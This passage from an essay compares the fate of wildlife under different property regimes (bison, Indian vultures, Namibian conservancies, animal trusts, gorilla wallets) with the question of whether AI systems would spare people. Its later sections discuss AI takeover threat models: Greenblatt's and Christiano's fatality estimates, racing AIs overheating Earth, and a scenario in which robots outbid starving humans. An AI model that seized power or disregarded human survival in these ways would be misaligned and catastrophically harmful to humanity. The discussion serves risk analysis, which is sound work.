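At ordinary interest rates, even a company that owned the bison and cared only about money would have kept millions of them, so the lack of an owner explains much of the slaughter. However, the table's figures apply only if the grass had no more profitable use. If cattle would have earned more on it, the company would have cleared the bison.

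Demsetz's theory suggests that someone should have claimed the herds once the hides became valuable. The economist Dean Lueck argues that no one did because bison were too difficult to handle and needed too much fenced land. Taylor puts more weight on the hide market. Bison hides didn't become more valuable as the herds shrank, because cattle hides were a good substitute, so there was little incentive to conserve the animals. The law also changed too slowly to keep up with the market, which reacted at once. The Lakota, who depended on the herds, had a treaty right to hunt them but no way to make the hide hunters stop.

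Bison would have gained little from being able to negotiate, because the hunters wanted their skins and a live bison could have offered nothing as profitable.

### The farmer's marsh

Farmers seldom want anything from the wild animals they displace, and the land usually has an owner. Suppose a farmer could earn an extra $5,000 a year by draining a marsh where rare birds nest. Keeping the marsh is worth $5 a year to each of 2,000 birdwatchers, or $10,000 in all. If they paid the farmer $6,000 a year not to drain it, he and the birdwatchers would all be better off. But each birdwatcher knows that her $5 will hardly affect the result, so she keeps it, and the farmer drains the marsh.

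A landowner with secure title to a marsh can stop anyone else from draining it, but the title gives him no reason to leave it wet. Clearer ownership would help more on forest frontiers, where settlers clear public land in the hope that the state will later recognise it as theirs.

The birds in this example are popular, but most species have no admirers. If each birdwatcher would pay only $1, even a perfect bargain would end with the marsh drained, just as Coase's factory would go on killing the fish in the stream if nobody wanted to catch them.

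When wild animals appear in disputes between neighbours, they are often pests. Coase discusses *Boulston's case* (1597), in which a landowner made burrows for rabbits. The rabbits multiplied and ate a neighbour's corn, and the neighbour sued and lost. The judges reasoned that the landowner did not own the wild rabbits, so he wasn't responsible for what they ate, and that the neighbour was free to kill any that came onto his land.

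Coase found this rule too rigid, since it meant that someone who encouraged rabbits could never be liable. He wanted courts to weigh the benefits against the harm, as they do with smoke, regardless of who owns the rabbits. He noted that a later court had been willing to stop a man from keeping a manure heap that bred flies, without asking who owned the flies. His proposal is fairer to the neighbour, but it still treats the rabbits only as an unowned cause of damage and gives their interests no more weight than those of the fish.

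### India's vultures

India once had perhaps 50 million vultures, and farmers relied on them to dispose of dead cattle. Vultures can strip a cow to the bone within 40 minutes. In the 1990s, the patent on the painkiller diclofenac expired, and farmers began giving the drug to their cattle. Vultures that fed on treated carcasses died of kidney failure. Within a few years, their numbers had fallen by more than 95 per cent. The farmers hadn't meant to harm the vultures and gained nothing from their deaths.

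Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimated how the loss of vultures affected human death rates. They used ecologists' habitat data to identify which districts suited vultures well and which suited them badly, then compared how death rates changed in the two groups after the collapse. For example, if death rates had risen by 7 per cent in the districts that suited vultures and 2 per cent in the others, this method would attribute the extra 5 percentage points to the loss of the birds.

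The actual increase was 4.7 per cent, or about 104,000 extra deaths a year among 430 million people. Valuing each life at $665,000, Frank and Sudarshan put the damage at $69.4 billion a year.

The estimate would be wrong if something else had begun killing people in the vulture districts at the same time. But the result held up when Frank and Sudarshan accounted for where livestock were most numerous. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, EPIC's summary of the research, also reports evidence of how the deaths could have happened: the affected districts had more dogs and dirtier water, and sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply.

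### Why nobody paid to save them

The damage comes to about $160 a year for each of the 430 million people. Treating cattle with a painkiller that doesn't harm vultures would have cost far less, so by Coase's reasoning, people should have paid farmers to switch.

At first, nobody knew there was anything to bargain over. Researchers didn't identify diclofenac as the cause until 2004, when most of the vultures were already dead, and Frank and Sudarshan published their estimate of the human deaths twenty years later. The birds couldn't tell anyone they were ill. If 50 million people had developed kidney failure, doctors would have started looking for a cause much sooner.

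Finding the cause didn't lead to a bargain either. No one owned the vultures, so no one could sue for their loss. Anyone who wanted to pay for safer treatment would have had to reach millions of farmers, and each family could leave others to pay. A farmer who switched alone would have achieved very little, because the local vultures also fed on other farmers' cattle. Frank and Sudarshan describe a similar problem with burying dead cattle deep. Few farmers do it, because the farmer bears the cost of digging, while everyone nearby shares the harm from a carcass left on a dump.

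India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, but farmers could still get doses meant for people. It has since banned several other painkillers that kill vultures, but Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024) reports that undercover checks still find the banned drugs widely on sale in Indian pharmacies. The large number of small buyers makes the bans difficult to enforce, much as it would have made bargaining difficult.

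Grace's explanation fits this case poorly. Farmers had long supplied vultures with carcasses, and the vultures disposed of them in return. Neither side needed to understand the other for this exchange to work, but it didn't protect the birds.

The vultures' deaths did people enormous harm, but that gave the vultures no leverage. The prospect of harm restrains someone only if he knows about it and will bear enough of it himself. A farmer choosing a painkiller for his cow in 1998 didn't know that it would kill vultures, and most of the people who died as a result were strangers to him.

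### Sloths and pigs

The comparison with animals is awkward for Assadi's view that AIs would respect the property of people far less capable than themselves. In their conversation on AXRP, Filan pointed out that people don't treat less capable creatures this way. Assadi replied that animals can't grasp the idea of a trade. Filan answered that animals do seem to understand "don't kill me", and people don't grant them even that.

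Assadi then said that reciprocity was missing, since animals kill one another and sometimes kill people. So Filan brought up sloths, which are peaceful and lose their forests anyway. According to a note in the transcript, though, four of the six sloth species are doing fine.

Filan's stronger example was the pig. If fear of being next protects the weak, people should already be sparing pigs to set a good example for AI. Assadi agreed that they aren't, but replied that most people have never considered the argument, whereas every AI will know that better AIs may follow. He also said that people want pigs in particular because they taste good, while an AI would have no such craving for human bodies. He wondered whether he ought to become a vegetarian again. Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, although they have had every chance to think about the argument.

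The point about taste applies to pigs but not to sloths, because people don't clear forests to eat sloths. Similarly, an AI with no interest in human bodies could still want the land that people live on.

Human history also suggests that understanding agreements matters less than Assadi supposes. Newborn heirs keep their estates even though they can't understand a contract, and the Cherokee lost their land despite understanding treaties. In Tasmania, the governor's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the survivors to leave by talking to them, although Assadi treats negotiation there as impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Some historians think Robinson promised that they could return. If so, the Tasmanians' problem was that they couldn't make the government keep its word.

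People who make wills have a reason to protect newborn heirs, and people who expect to grow old have a reason to protect pensioners. They have no similar reason to protect a wild animal such as a sloth, because they don't expect to become one.

### What people can do that animals cannot

People can protect themselves by owning land, which the marsh birds could not do. A company that wants to drain someone else's marsh needs the owner's permission, though a tenant whose lease is ending may have to leave along with the birds. Owning land helps less against harm that travels through things people don't own, such as the air or a river.

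They can also say what is hurting them and ask for it to stop, though getting it stopped can take a long time. British factory inspectors were warning about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999. Thousands of workers died from breathing it, even though, unlike the vultures, they could speak, vote and sue.

If talking fails, people can retaliate. Assadi pointed out that weak groups often inflict serious losses on those who try to conquer them, as insurgents do. Filan added that the more valuable things AIs owned, the more there would be for people to break, unless AIs also became much better at guarding them. This gives people leverage, but using it is dangerous. Farmers across much of Europe exterminated wolves because wolves killed their sheep, and Assadi was "not at all optimistic" about what would happen to people who waged a terrorist campaign against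 AIs.

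## What happened when animals were given owners, guardians or money

Explanations differ on whether wild animals lost out because they lacked an owner, money, a way to talk to people or leverage. People have since given some animals an owner, a fund or a lawyer, and how those animals fared gives some idea of which of these mattered.

### Game that pays its way

Under the rule of capture, a farmer gained little by sparing an antelope that his neighbour could shoot. Several governments in southern Africa changed this. From 1975, commercial farmers in what is now Zimbabwe could use and sell the wildlife on their land. Since 1991, South African landowners with proper fences have kept ownership of their game even if it escapes.

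Namibia gave similar rights to poor communities. Hunting, war and drought had reduced the numbers of many of its large species in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Effects of Community-Based Natural Resource Management on Household Welfare in Namibia*. A 1996 law let people on communal land form conservancies with the right to benefit from local wildlife. A conservancy can sell hunting trips, go into business with a tourist lodge or share out the meat. Most of the money comes from tourists and foreign hunters. The conservancy employs game guards, and the government sets hunting quotas.

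Namibia now has 87 conservancies covering about 40 million acres, according to WWF's *Namibia for Life*. Namibian Sun's *Community conservation creates over 2 000 jobs* reports that community conservation added N$1.075 billion to national income in 2023 and supported 2,340 jobs, in areas with about 245,000 residents. Only part of that income reached the residents. Wildlife numbers have generally risen since 1990, according to AITS Afrika's *Conservation programme boosts Namibia's economy by billions*, although some species are hard to count and drought has recently reduced numbers in the north-west.

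This fits the view that animals do better when somebody profits from keeping them alive. But the new rights don't explain all of the recovery. Namibia's long war also ended around 1990, and *CBNRM and landscape approaches to conservation in Kunene Region, post-Independence* describes how earlier projects in the north-west had already helped wildlife recover by treating local people as its caretakers, even though they had no legal right to sell anything.

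A conservancy can profit from elephants while some of its members lose money. Suppose 100 families share $10,000 a year equally in hunting fees, and elephants destroy $400 worth of crops on each of the five farms nearest the forest. The community gains $8,000 overall, but those five families each lose $300 even after receiving their share of the fees. *Transfrontier Conservation Areas and Human-Wildlife Conflict* describes a survey in north-eastern Namibia in which 60 per cent of respondents thought conflict with wildlife had increased and 32 per cent thought it had decreased. The most common complaints were damaged crops and dead livestock.

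In Zimbabwe, some of the money did not reach the people who lived with the animals. *More than Just Story Telling* explains that an early programme, WINDFALL, failed partly because it shared hunting revenue with district authorities and left out the villages. Its better-known successor, CAMPFIRE, also gave legal authority over wildlife to district councils.

Governments can override these arrangements too. During the 2024 drought, Namibia announced a cull of 723 wild animals, including 83 elephants, to provide meat. Steynberg reports in *Hardship and progress for elephant conservation, new report shows* that the cull spared the desert herds one charity works to protect but took elephants from the wider area.

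### Two thousand rhinos and no bidders

Another weakness of private ownership is that an owner can lose interest in an animal when it loses its market value. John Hume, a South African businessman, bred about 2,000 white rhinos, roughly an eighth of the world's total, and paid for armed guards to keep poachers away. He hoped to cover the cost by selling horn, which grows back after it is cut. But international trade in rhino horn had been illegal since 1977, and governments kept the ban because they feared that legal sales would make it easier to pass off poached horn as legal.

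In 2023 Hume still had secure title to the herd, but he was running out of money to pay its guards, and he put the animals up for auction with a minimum bid of $10 million. Nobody bid. African Parks, a charity, bought the herd that September and planned to release it into protected areas over the next ten years.

### Renting a rice field

Birds that migrate through California's Central Valley need shallow water for a few weeks at a time, but farms have replaced most of the valley's wetlands. In 2014 The Nature Conservancy, an American charity, began renting temporary wetlands for them. It uses birdwatchers' records to predict where the birds will need water, then asks rice farmers to name a price for keeping their fields flooded for a few more weeks. It accepts the offers that benefit the birds most per dollar.

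Suppose the charity has $10,000, and four farmers with equally good fields ask for $2,000, $3,000, $5,000 and $8,000. It accepts the three cheapest offers. The birds don't need any particular field, so a farmer who asks for much more than his costs may lose the contract to a neighbour, and nobody can hold out as the owners of Guidacres could.

The charity rented about 10,000 acres in the first season. In 2017, Mark Reynolds and colleagues reported that these fields attracted many more shorebirds than similar fields outside the scheme. That is good evidence that the birds used the water, but it doesn't show how many more survived the journey.

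As with the farmer's marsh, the birds' supporters have to pay, and free-riding limits what they give. The charity also has to pay again every season. In a drought, farmers want more for their water just when the birds have the fewest other places to land.

In Kenya's Maasai Mara, tourism companies pay landowners to keep land open for wildlife. *Trade-offs for climate-resilient pastoral livelihoods in wildlife conservancies in the Mara ecosystem* reports a survey of 258 households in one part of the Mara. Just over half received such payments, which averaged $1,135 in 2009–10. When the pandemic stopped tourism in 2020, many conservancies cut their payments even though lions were as rare as before, and some conservancies needed loans and donations to keep going.

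### Land held in trust

If animals owned their habitat, they wouldn't depend on someone paying to rent it for them each year. In *Animal Property Rights* (2018), Karen Bradshaw proposed that wild animals should own land through trusts. Human trustees would manage each trust for all the animals living on the land, under rules set by a private body of biologists. Trustees who broke the rules could lose their position.

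Bradshaw rejected giving each animal its own share because that would require a census of animals that keep moving. She was also wary of giving land to single species. The trustees of an invasive fish, for example, might use its water rights to wipe out native fish.

Congress could start by transferring 150 million acres of wildlife refuges to such trusts, and private landowners could add to them. Most American states already allow trusts for pets. The billionaire Leona Helmsley left $12 million to her dog, Trouble, though a judge cut this to $2 million after her family objected. The Revelator reports that Bradshaw is using similar laws to give rights in her own land in Phoenix to the bobcats, rabbits and other animals that live there.

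In an interview with UVA Law (2021), host Mike Livermore asked what would change on public land that the government already manages for wildlife. Bradshaw answered that a future Congress could sell a refuge, whereas the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Land owned by the trust would therefore be safer, but the government could still take it for public use by paying roughly its market price, much as mill owners could flood a meadow. The trust could use the money to buy land elsewhere, but that would do little for a lizard that lived on the old site.

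American law already partly protects Coase's fish. Bradshaw points to six statutes under which the government must claim damages when, for example, a chemical spill ruins wildlife habitat on public land. The government may spend the money only on helping the injured species. A factory covered by such a statute must take the fish into account even if no angler wants to catch them, although people still decide what the fish are worth.

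Bradshaw's trusts would protect the animals' land better than they would protect the animals themselves. People could still shoot the animals wherever hunting laws allowed it, and she worries that if states relaxed those laws, people might kill animals to get at their land. The trustees could ban hunting on the trust's property, but a wolf that wandered off it would lose that protection. Neighbours could also sue the trusts, for instance for letting a wildfire spread, because the trusts wouldn't have the legal immunity that protects government land managers.

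### A guardian at the meeting

The Australian philosopher John Hadley had earlier proposed a more modest right. Under his scheme, the human landowner keeps the land but must consider the animals' interests in good faith when deciding how to use it (Hadley 2017, *Animal property rights*). Before developing the land, the owner must negotiate with a guardian who represents the animals. The guardian can try to persuade the owner to change, delay or drop the plan (CRC Research, *Talk To Their Lawyer*).

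This gives animals a representative, but in Coase's terms the guardian has little to bargain with because she has no money to offer. The owner can still build in at least some cases, though he may have to make provision for the animals. Milburn (2017), in *John Hadley*, doubts that the arrangement amounts to property, since people may use air and sunlight without owning them. Milburn also points out that a developer could avoid the guardian's objections by shooting all the rabbits first, which would leave no rabbits with an interest in using the land.

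### A forest that stopped a mine

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature legal rights and lets anyone go to court to enforce them. The government had granted mining concessions covering much of Los Cedros, a cloud forest that is home to spectacled bears and endangered spider monkeys. The local municipality challenged the mining project. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the project violated the forest's rights, as well as local people's rights to water and to be consulted, and banned mining there.

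This protects the forest more firmly than ownership would, because nobody can sell the right of Los Cedros to be free of mining, which is inalienable in Calabresi and Melamed's sense. Bradshaw's trustees could sell their land, and Hume could put his rhinos up for auction. The court also didn't need to know what anyone would pay to save the monkeys.

The right still depends on someone bringing a case and on the government obeying the court. Ecuador has continued to allow mines and oil wells elsewhere. The right also depends on voters, who in November 2025 rejected the president's proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution, which might have left out the rights of nature.

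Other attempts have failed because the court had too little authority. The White Earth Band of Ojibwe, a Native American nation in Minnesota, passed a law in 2018 recognising the rights of wild rice. It then sued the state in tribal court on the rice's behalf, because Minnesota had let a pipeline company pump billions of gallons of groundwater during construction. The pipeline opened in 2021. In 2022, the nation's own appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over what outsiders did beyond the reservation.

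An Indian state court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons in 2017 and named officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, partly because it wasn't clear who would have to pay if a river flooded and killed someone. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling less than four months after it was made.

### Gorillas with digital wallets

None of these animals had their own money. In *Digital wallets for endangered wild animals*, Ledgard and Meijaard (2021) proposed giving such animals money, starting with great apes. Jonathan Ledgard, a novelist and former foreign correspondent, founded the company Tehanu to test the idea, which he calls interspecies money.

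Tehanu's pilot covered a group of 19 mountain gorillas in Rwanda. Finextra's *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation* explains that software recognises each gorilla by its nose print and links it to a digital wallet. AI uses research on gorillas to work out which jobs would improve the animal's life. Local people who do these jobs, such as removing a snare or checking on a gorilla's health, receive payment from the wallet through their phones. According to Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*, the first payment was in August 2024, with Tehanu acting as the gorillas' trustee.

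The published results are mostly about the payments. According to *Money as Memory* (2025), the announcement of a talk by Ledgard, the pilot showed that the wallets could pay for things in line with the interests the AI had inferred. In *Gorillas with Digital Wallets* (2025), Adastra, which helped build the system, claims that the AI identified the gorillas' true priorities more accurately than scientists did, because it lacked human bias. This claim is hard to test because the gorillas cannot confirm it and the AI had learned about gorillas from scientists' papers. Neither account reports that the gorillas became healthier or more numerous.

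Such an effect would be hard to detect anyway, because Brookings estimates that the population grows by 3 per cent a year. ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* reports that the money came from existing conservation funds. If so, the wallets changed how people spent the money but did not necessarily add to it.

Mountain gorillas are also a poor test of whether money would help wildlife in general, because people already pay so much to see them. The Taipei Times (2019) reports that tickets bring in more than replacing the rainforest with potato farms and cattle would. Enlarging the park may do more for the gorillas than the wallets have. By March 2026, the African Wildlife Foundation and its Rwandan partner had acquired more than 145 hectares from local residents through negotiated agreements, for the park and for resettlement sites.

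### Trustees whom nobody can sack

| Scheme | Who acts for the animals | Who pays | Who can end the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namibian conservancies | Residents and the government | Hunters, tourists and donors | Residents, or the government |
| Flooded rice fields | A charity | Donors | The donors, or the farmers when a contract ends |
| Bradshaw's trusts | Trustees | Whoever gives the land | Trustees, by selling, or the government, by paying |
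| Los Cedros | Anyone willing to sue | Those who would have gained from the mine | Voters, by changing the constitution |
| Gorilla wallets | Tehanu and its AI | Conservation funds | The funders |

The last column lists only people and human institutions. A title or a wallet gives people a new way to act for an animal, but the animal still can't make them act. These schemes therefore support the view that animals lost out mainly because they had no leverage, although an owner or a source of money clearly helped some of them.

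Bradshaw acknowledges that under her own proposal, a neighbour might bribe a trustee to sell timber or mineral rights cheaply. Animals such as ants and blackbirds couldn't sue the trustee or ask for a better one. Conservation charities might keep watch, but they raise much of their money from people who like pandas and whales, so they might neglect less popular species. Bradshaw replies that officials who manage public land already face the same pressures. That's fair, although those officials have to answer to voters, some of whom care about birds.

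It is harder to find people to act for unpopular animals. Bradshaw cites a finding that between 1989 and 1993, 12 of 236 vertebrate species received 40 per cent of the American money spent on helping such species recover. Tehanu chose gorillas partly because scientists had studied them thoroughly. It plans to try elephants and ancient beech trees next, but an obscure beetle has no admirers, and there is little research from which an AI could infer its needs. Bradshaw's trusts would help such a beetle if it lived on land that donors had bought for bears.

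### People with cleverer agents

A person represented by one of Krier's AI agents would start in a much better position than a gorilla. She can tell the agent what she wants, complain if she doesn't get it, and switch to another agent. If she owns something, she can also pay for the agent herself rather than depend on a donor who might lose interest.

These advantages shrink as the agent becomes more capable than its client. She can't easily judge advice she doesn't understand, and if she asks a second agent to check the first, she has to trust that one too. Adastra's claim about the gorillas would be more worrying if someone made it about her, because if her agent's supplier believed it knew her true priorities better than she did, it might dismiss her objections as human bias.

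Los Cedros suggests one safeguard, which is to bar agents from selling certain things. A law could prevent any agent from trading away essentials such as its client's home or water supply, however good the offer looked. This would protect the client from a disloyal agent, and compliance would be easier to check than the quality of a negotiation. But it would also stop her from selling when she needed to, as Derek did when he sold his book to buy medicine.

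For everything else, she would have to judge the agent by its results, which give her only limited information. For example, if the agent lets the factory next door emit smoke in return for $60, she can see that the money has arrived, but she may never find out that the factory would have paid $79.

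## What it would cost an AI-run economy to spare people

The factory next door would stop emitting smoke for a little over $80, because the smoke saves it no more than that. An economy run by AI systems might also spare people if doing so were cheap enough. A few researchers have tried to estimate the cost in an extreme case, where AIs hold effectively all the power and expand their industry until people can't live on Earth. They put it at about a billionth of what the AIs would eventually own, or less. Somebody would still need a reason to pay it.

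### How industry could overheat the planet

Industry could make the Earth uninhabitable even if no AI intended to harm people. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and no filter can remove it. People's energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat to each square metre of the Earth's surface, while absorbed sunlight supplies about 238 watts.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled what would happen if energy use kept growing. In their model, a planet warms until it radiates away as much heat as it receives. If industry adds Q watts per square metre, the Earth's average temperature becomes 288 × (1 + Q/238)^¼ kelvin, which gives roughly these results:

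| Average warming | Energy use compared with today | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if use doubles every year | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 500 times | 315 years | 9 years | Ecosystems may collapse worldwide |
| 12°C | 1,000 times | 350 years | 10 years | Large regions become too hot for people |
| 42°C | 4,300 times | 420 years | 12 years | The planet starts to lose its water |

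Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800. The table leaves out greenhouse gases and assumes the energy comes from sources such as nuclear reactors. Solar panels on the ground would add at most about 30 per cent as much heat, because the Earth already absorbs most of the light that reaches it.

Yearly doubling is speculative. Some forecasters expect AIs to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, within a few years of automating AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) urges these forecasters to think harder about what building one would involve.

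### A month's delay

AIs could avoid overheating people by moving their heaviest industry into space before it grew too large, or by building cooled shelters first. Either would slow their expansion. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thought it would use up well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach.

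A delay reduces the resources available because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the region a civilisation could ever reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, and the loss would reach a billionth only after about five years. So Greenblatt's conclusion holds even if his estimate of a month is badly wrong. That estimate is a guess, since nobody has designed shelters for 8 billion people or worked out how quickly machines could build them.

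Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had earlier estimated the cost at between a billionth and a trillionth, and thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly. His agreement with Greenblatt is weak confirmation, because both men used much the same reasoning to reach their figures.

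Greenblatt's estimate still implies a lot of danger, even though sparing people would take few resources. If misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, took over, he thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly themselves, or another party that cared, such as an alien civilisation, might compensate them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs would have such a motive and it would be enough.

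He then adjusts for AIs that care more strongly and AIs that don't want to expand quickly. He estimates about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want people dead, he expects about half of all people to die. Christiano likewise put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent.

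These percentages are Greenblatt's personal judgements, and he describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The arithmetic shows how his beliefs fit together, but there is no record of past AI takeovers to check those beliefs against.

### Seventy-seven dollars from a billionaire

The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so AIs that built a Dyson sphere would lose very little energy by leaving a gap for that light. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that expecting them to do so is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He could easily afford to send it, but he won't. If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that keeping forty-one stones in your house would cost almost nothing, yet you almost certainly don't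 do it.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks AIs will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is big. It doesn't refute Greenblatt, who agrees that completely indifferent AIs with all the power would kill everyone, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely complete indifference is. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a slight interest in people would help, because an AI might satisfy it better with something other than the people who already exist.

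One reader of Greenblatt's essay objected that an AI which cares slightly about people need not give them even a small share of its resources. By Ord's figures, a year's delay loses about three galaxies. An AI that values humanity's survival as much as half a galaxy would accept a month's delay, which loses a quarter of a galaxy, but would let everyone die to avoid a year's delay. A different AI might be willing to use a billionth of its resources on people, however much it had, and so would accept a delay of several years.

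Greenblatt replied that he had the second kind of caring in mind. He thinks it is fairly natural, since even people who mostly care about total happiness probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. That is a reasonable observation about people, but whether AIs would be similar depends on how training shapes their motives, which nobody understands well.

### When a month is expensive

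Greenblatt's estimate of a billionth also depends on the AIs being patient. An AI that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, as a business might, would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4 per cent of everything it was ever going to get, which is 4 million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt replies that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover, which itself takes time, and would be more willing to accept a deal from people instead.

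An AI that faces competition could also lose a lot from a short delay. Suppose two equally large AIs each double their industry every month, and will eventually divide the reachable stars in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, it ends up half the size of its rival and gets a third of the stars instead of half. If both pause, each still gets half of a total that is one part in 60 billion smaller. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

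The number of AIs therefore affects people's safety in two opposite ways. If there are many, each has some reason to uphold human titles, for fear of losing its own property next, but each may also be in a race where sparing people would set it back. A single AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, but it would have no other AIs to fear and so would lack that reason to uphold their titles. The best case for people would be several AIs that could agree to pause the race together. Yudkowsky and Soares feared that AIs would be good enough at making agreements to leave people out of them, but the same skill could help AIs agree to a pause that saves people's lives.

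AIs might also want to keep people alive but never get round to it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job on things that are cheap, unimportant to them and unrelated to their other work. In a company with revenue of $1 trillion, a billionth is $1,000, and a meeting to decide who should handle the matter could cost more. He thinks AIs might manage such things better and considers this failure plausible but unlikely. India's farmers killed the vultures when a drug harmless to the birds would have cost little more, but at first they didn't know they were killing them, whereas AIs boiling an ocean would know they were killing people.

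Another reader argued that people would fight if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, which would give the AIs a reason to exterminate them. If this reader is right, fewer people would die by accident than Greenblatt expects, but only because the AIs would already have killed people deliberately.

### Starving beside a solar farm

Industry might also kill everyone without a takeover. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this happens although nobody intends it. Robots become common as assistants and friends, and people begin to argue that robots deserve rights. Some countries grant those rights, and robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all the work and buy most of what the economy produces. They also come to outnumber human voters.

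In more and more places, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases in some regions. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and most of the others starve.

Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility that people can avoid, and a story can't show how likely it is. But the story does show that Greenblatt's billionth may be the wrong price to look at, since nobody in it compares the price of saving humanity with the size of the universe. If a field would earn its owner $1,000 a year from food or $1,500 from solar power, growing food costs the owner a third of what the field could earn, no matter how many galaxies the economy might one day reach.

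Clear ownership of land could slow this process more than the story suggests. Critch and Tsimerman don't say who owned the farmland, and a family with its own field could refuse to sell and eat what it grew. People who buy their food would still be outbid, as the labourers in Bengal were, and toxic air would harm both groups.

The story also includes much of what Assadi recommends, since its robots have legal rights and earn wages. People lose their food supply while the property system is working normally, so the robots have no need to break it.

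### What a title would add

Legal title to property could supply the missing reason to spare people, because avoiding harm is so cheap that even a small chance of having to pay damages can outweigh the cost. For an AI with a fortune the size of Arnault's, spending a billionth of it to avoid harm would mean spending $170. If ruining someone's land would cost it $1 million in damages, it should take care as long as it thinks the chance of having to pay is more than about one in 6,000. Even a slow and unreliable court would therefore be enough.

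Property titles would also help with some of the obstacles to paying. A lawsuit would force an AI's legal department to deal with a forgotten $170 item. A court order could also stop the race, provided it bound every competitor. Otherwise, the AIs that obeyed it would fall behind the rest.

But Greenblatt's estimate applies to a world where AIs have already seized effectively all the power. He excludes cases in which they gained it through payments and deals that they mostly kept. In his scenario, a court has almost no chance of making the AIs pay unless they choose to obey it, so even enormous damages would not deter them. Property titles could do more before a takeover or in a world without one, but sparing people there might mean falling behind in a race with competitors or giving up a third of the income from a field.

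### Nobody owns the air

Even if courts worked well, people's property would not include everything they need to stay alive. On AXRP, Assadi said that people could own land, computing companies, the firms that make AIs, and basically anything else except the AIs themselves. But nobody owns the atmosphere, the high seas or the climate. Governments control the airspace above their countries and the waters near their coasts, but a farmer doesn't own the air her wheat needs.

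Someone who would accept a great loss of human power may still object to AIs making the atmosphere unlivable. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful" decline in which people lose much of their share of the world's wealth and influence but live on safely among AIs. Heating the atmosphere until everyone died would not fit that description. Property law alone might not treat the heating as a wrong, because AIs could heat the air without entering anyone's land or taking anything that anyone owned.

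The farmers of St Helens struggled to trace their losses to one of fifty chimneys. If millions of data centres gave off waste heat, no single data centre would noticeably affect a farmer's field.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE because melting glaciers had enlarged a lake above his town. He asked it to pay about half a per cent of the cost of flood protection, to match its share of the world's emissions. In 2025 a German appeal court dismissed his claim because a flood was unlikely to reach his house, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable to a property owner on another continent. American federal courts have been less receptive. When the Alaskan village of Kivalina sued oil and power companies over the erosion of its coast, an appeal court held in 2012 that Congress had left greenhouse gases to regulators.

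If courts followed the German reasoning, a thousand equal polluters could each pay a thousandth of the damage. That would help people who owned something the heat had damaged. People who rented their homes and bought their food would have little to claim for except harm to their health.

Regulation could protect people who own nothing. Salib and Goldstein describe rights to contract and own property as a prerequisite for regulating advanced AI, so they don't expect those rights to be enough on their own. If an AI owned assets, a government could fine it for overheating the air. The government could also cap the heat that industry releases. Either measure would work only if the AIs obeyed the government and the government still cared about people's survival.

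A legislature could also create the missing property right by putting the atmosphere in a trust for everyone alive, much as Bradshaw would do with land for animals. Anyone who wanted to heat the atmosphere would then need the trustees' permission. The law would probably have to forbid the trustees to sell, because they would be human, and *On Owning Galaxies* warns that an advanced AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign away everything they own.

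What a court orders when someone's property is harmed would matter as much as who owns it. In *Boomer*, the court let the cement plant keep running once it had paid for the permanent damage. A court that the AIs controlled might never order more than compensation, and the compensation might not be money. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and that scanning their brains and running the copies on computers would take the least. He estimates that this last option would use perhaps a trillionth of the AIs' resources, equivalent to 17 cents for someone as rich as Arnault.

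If a judge accepted a scan as full compensation for a ruined planet, AIs that only wanted to comply with the law would pay the 17 cents and boil the oceans. Anyone who didn't consider a copy of themselves a substitute for staying alive would need an injunction, and the AIs would have to obey it.
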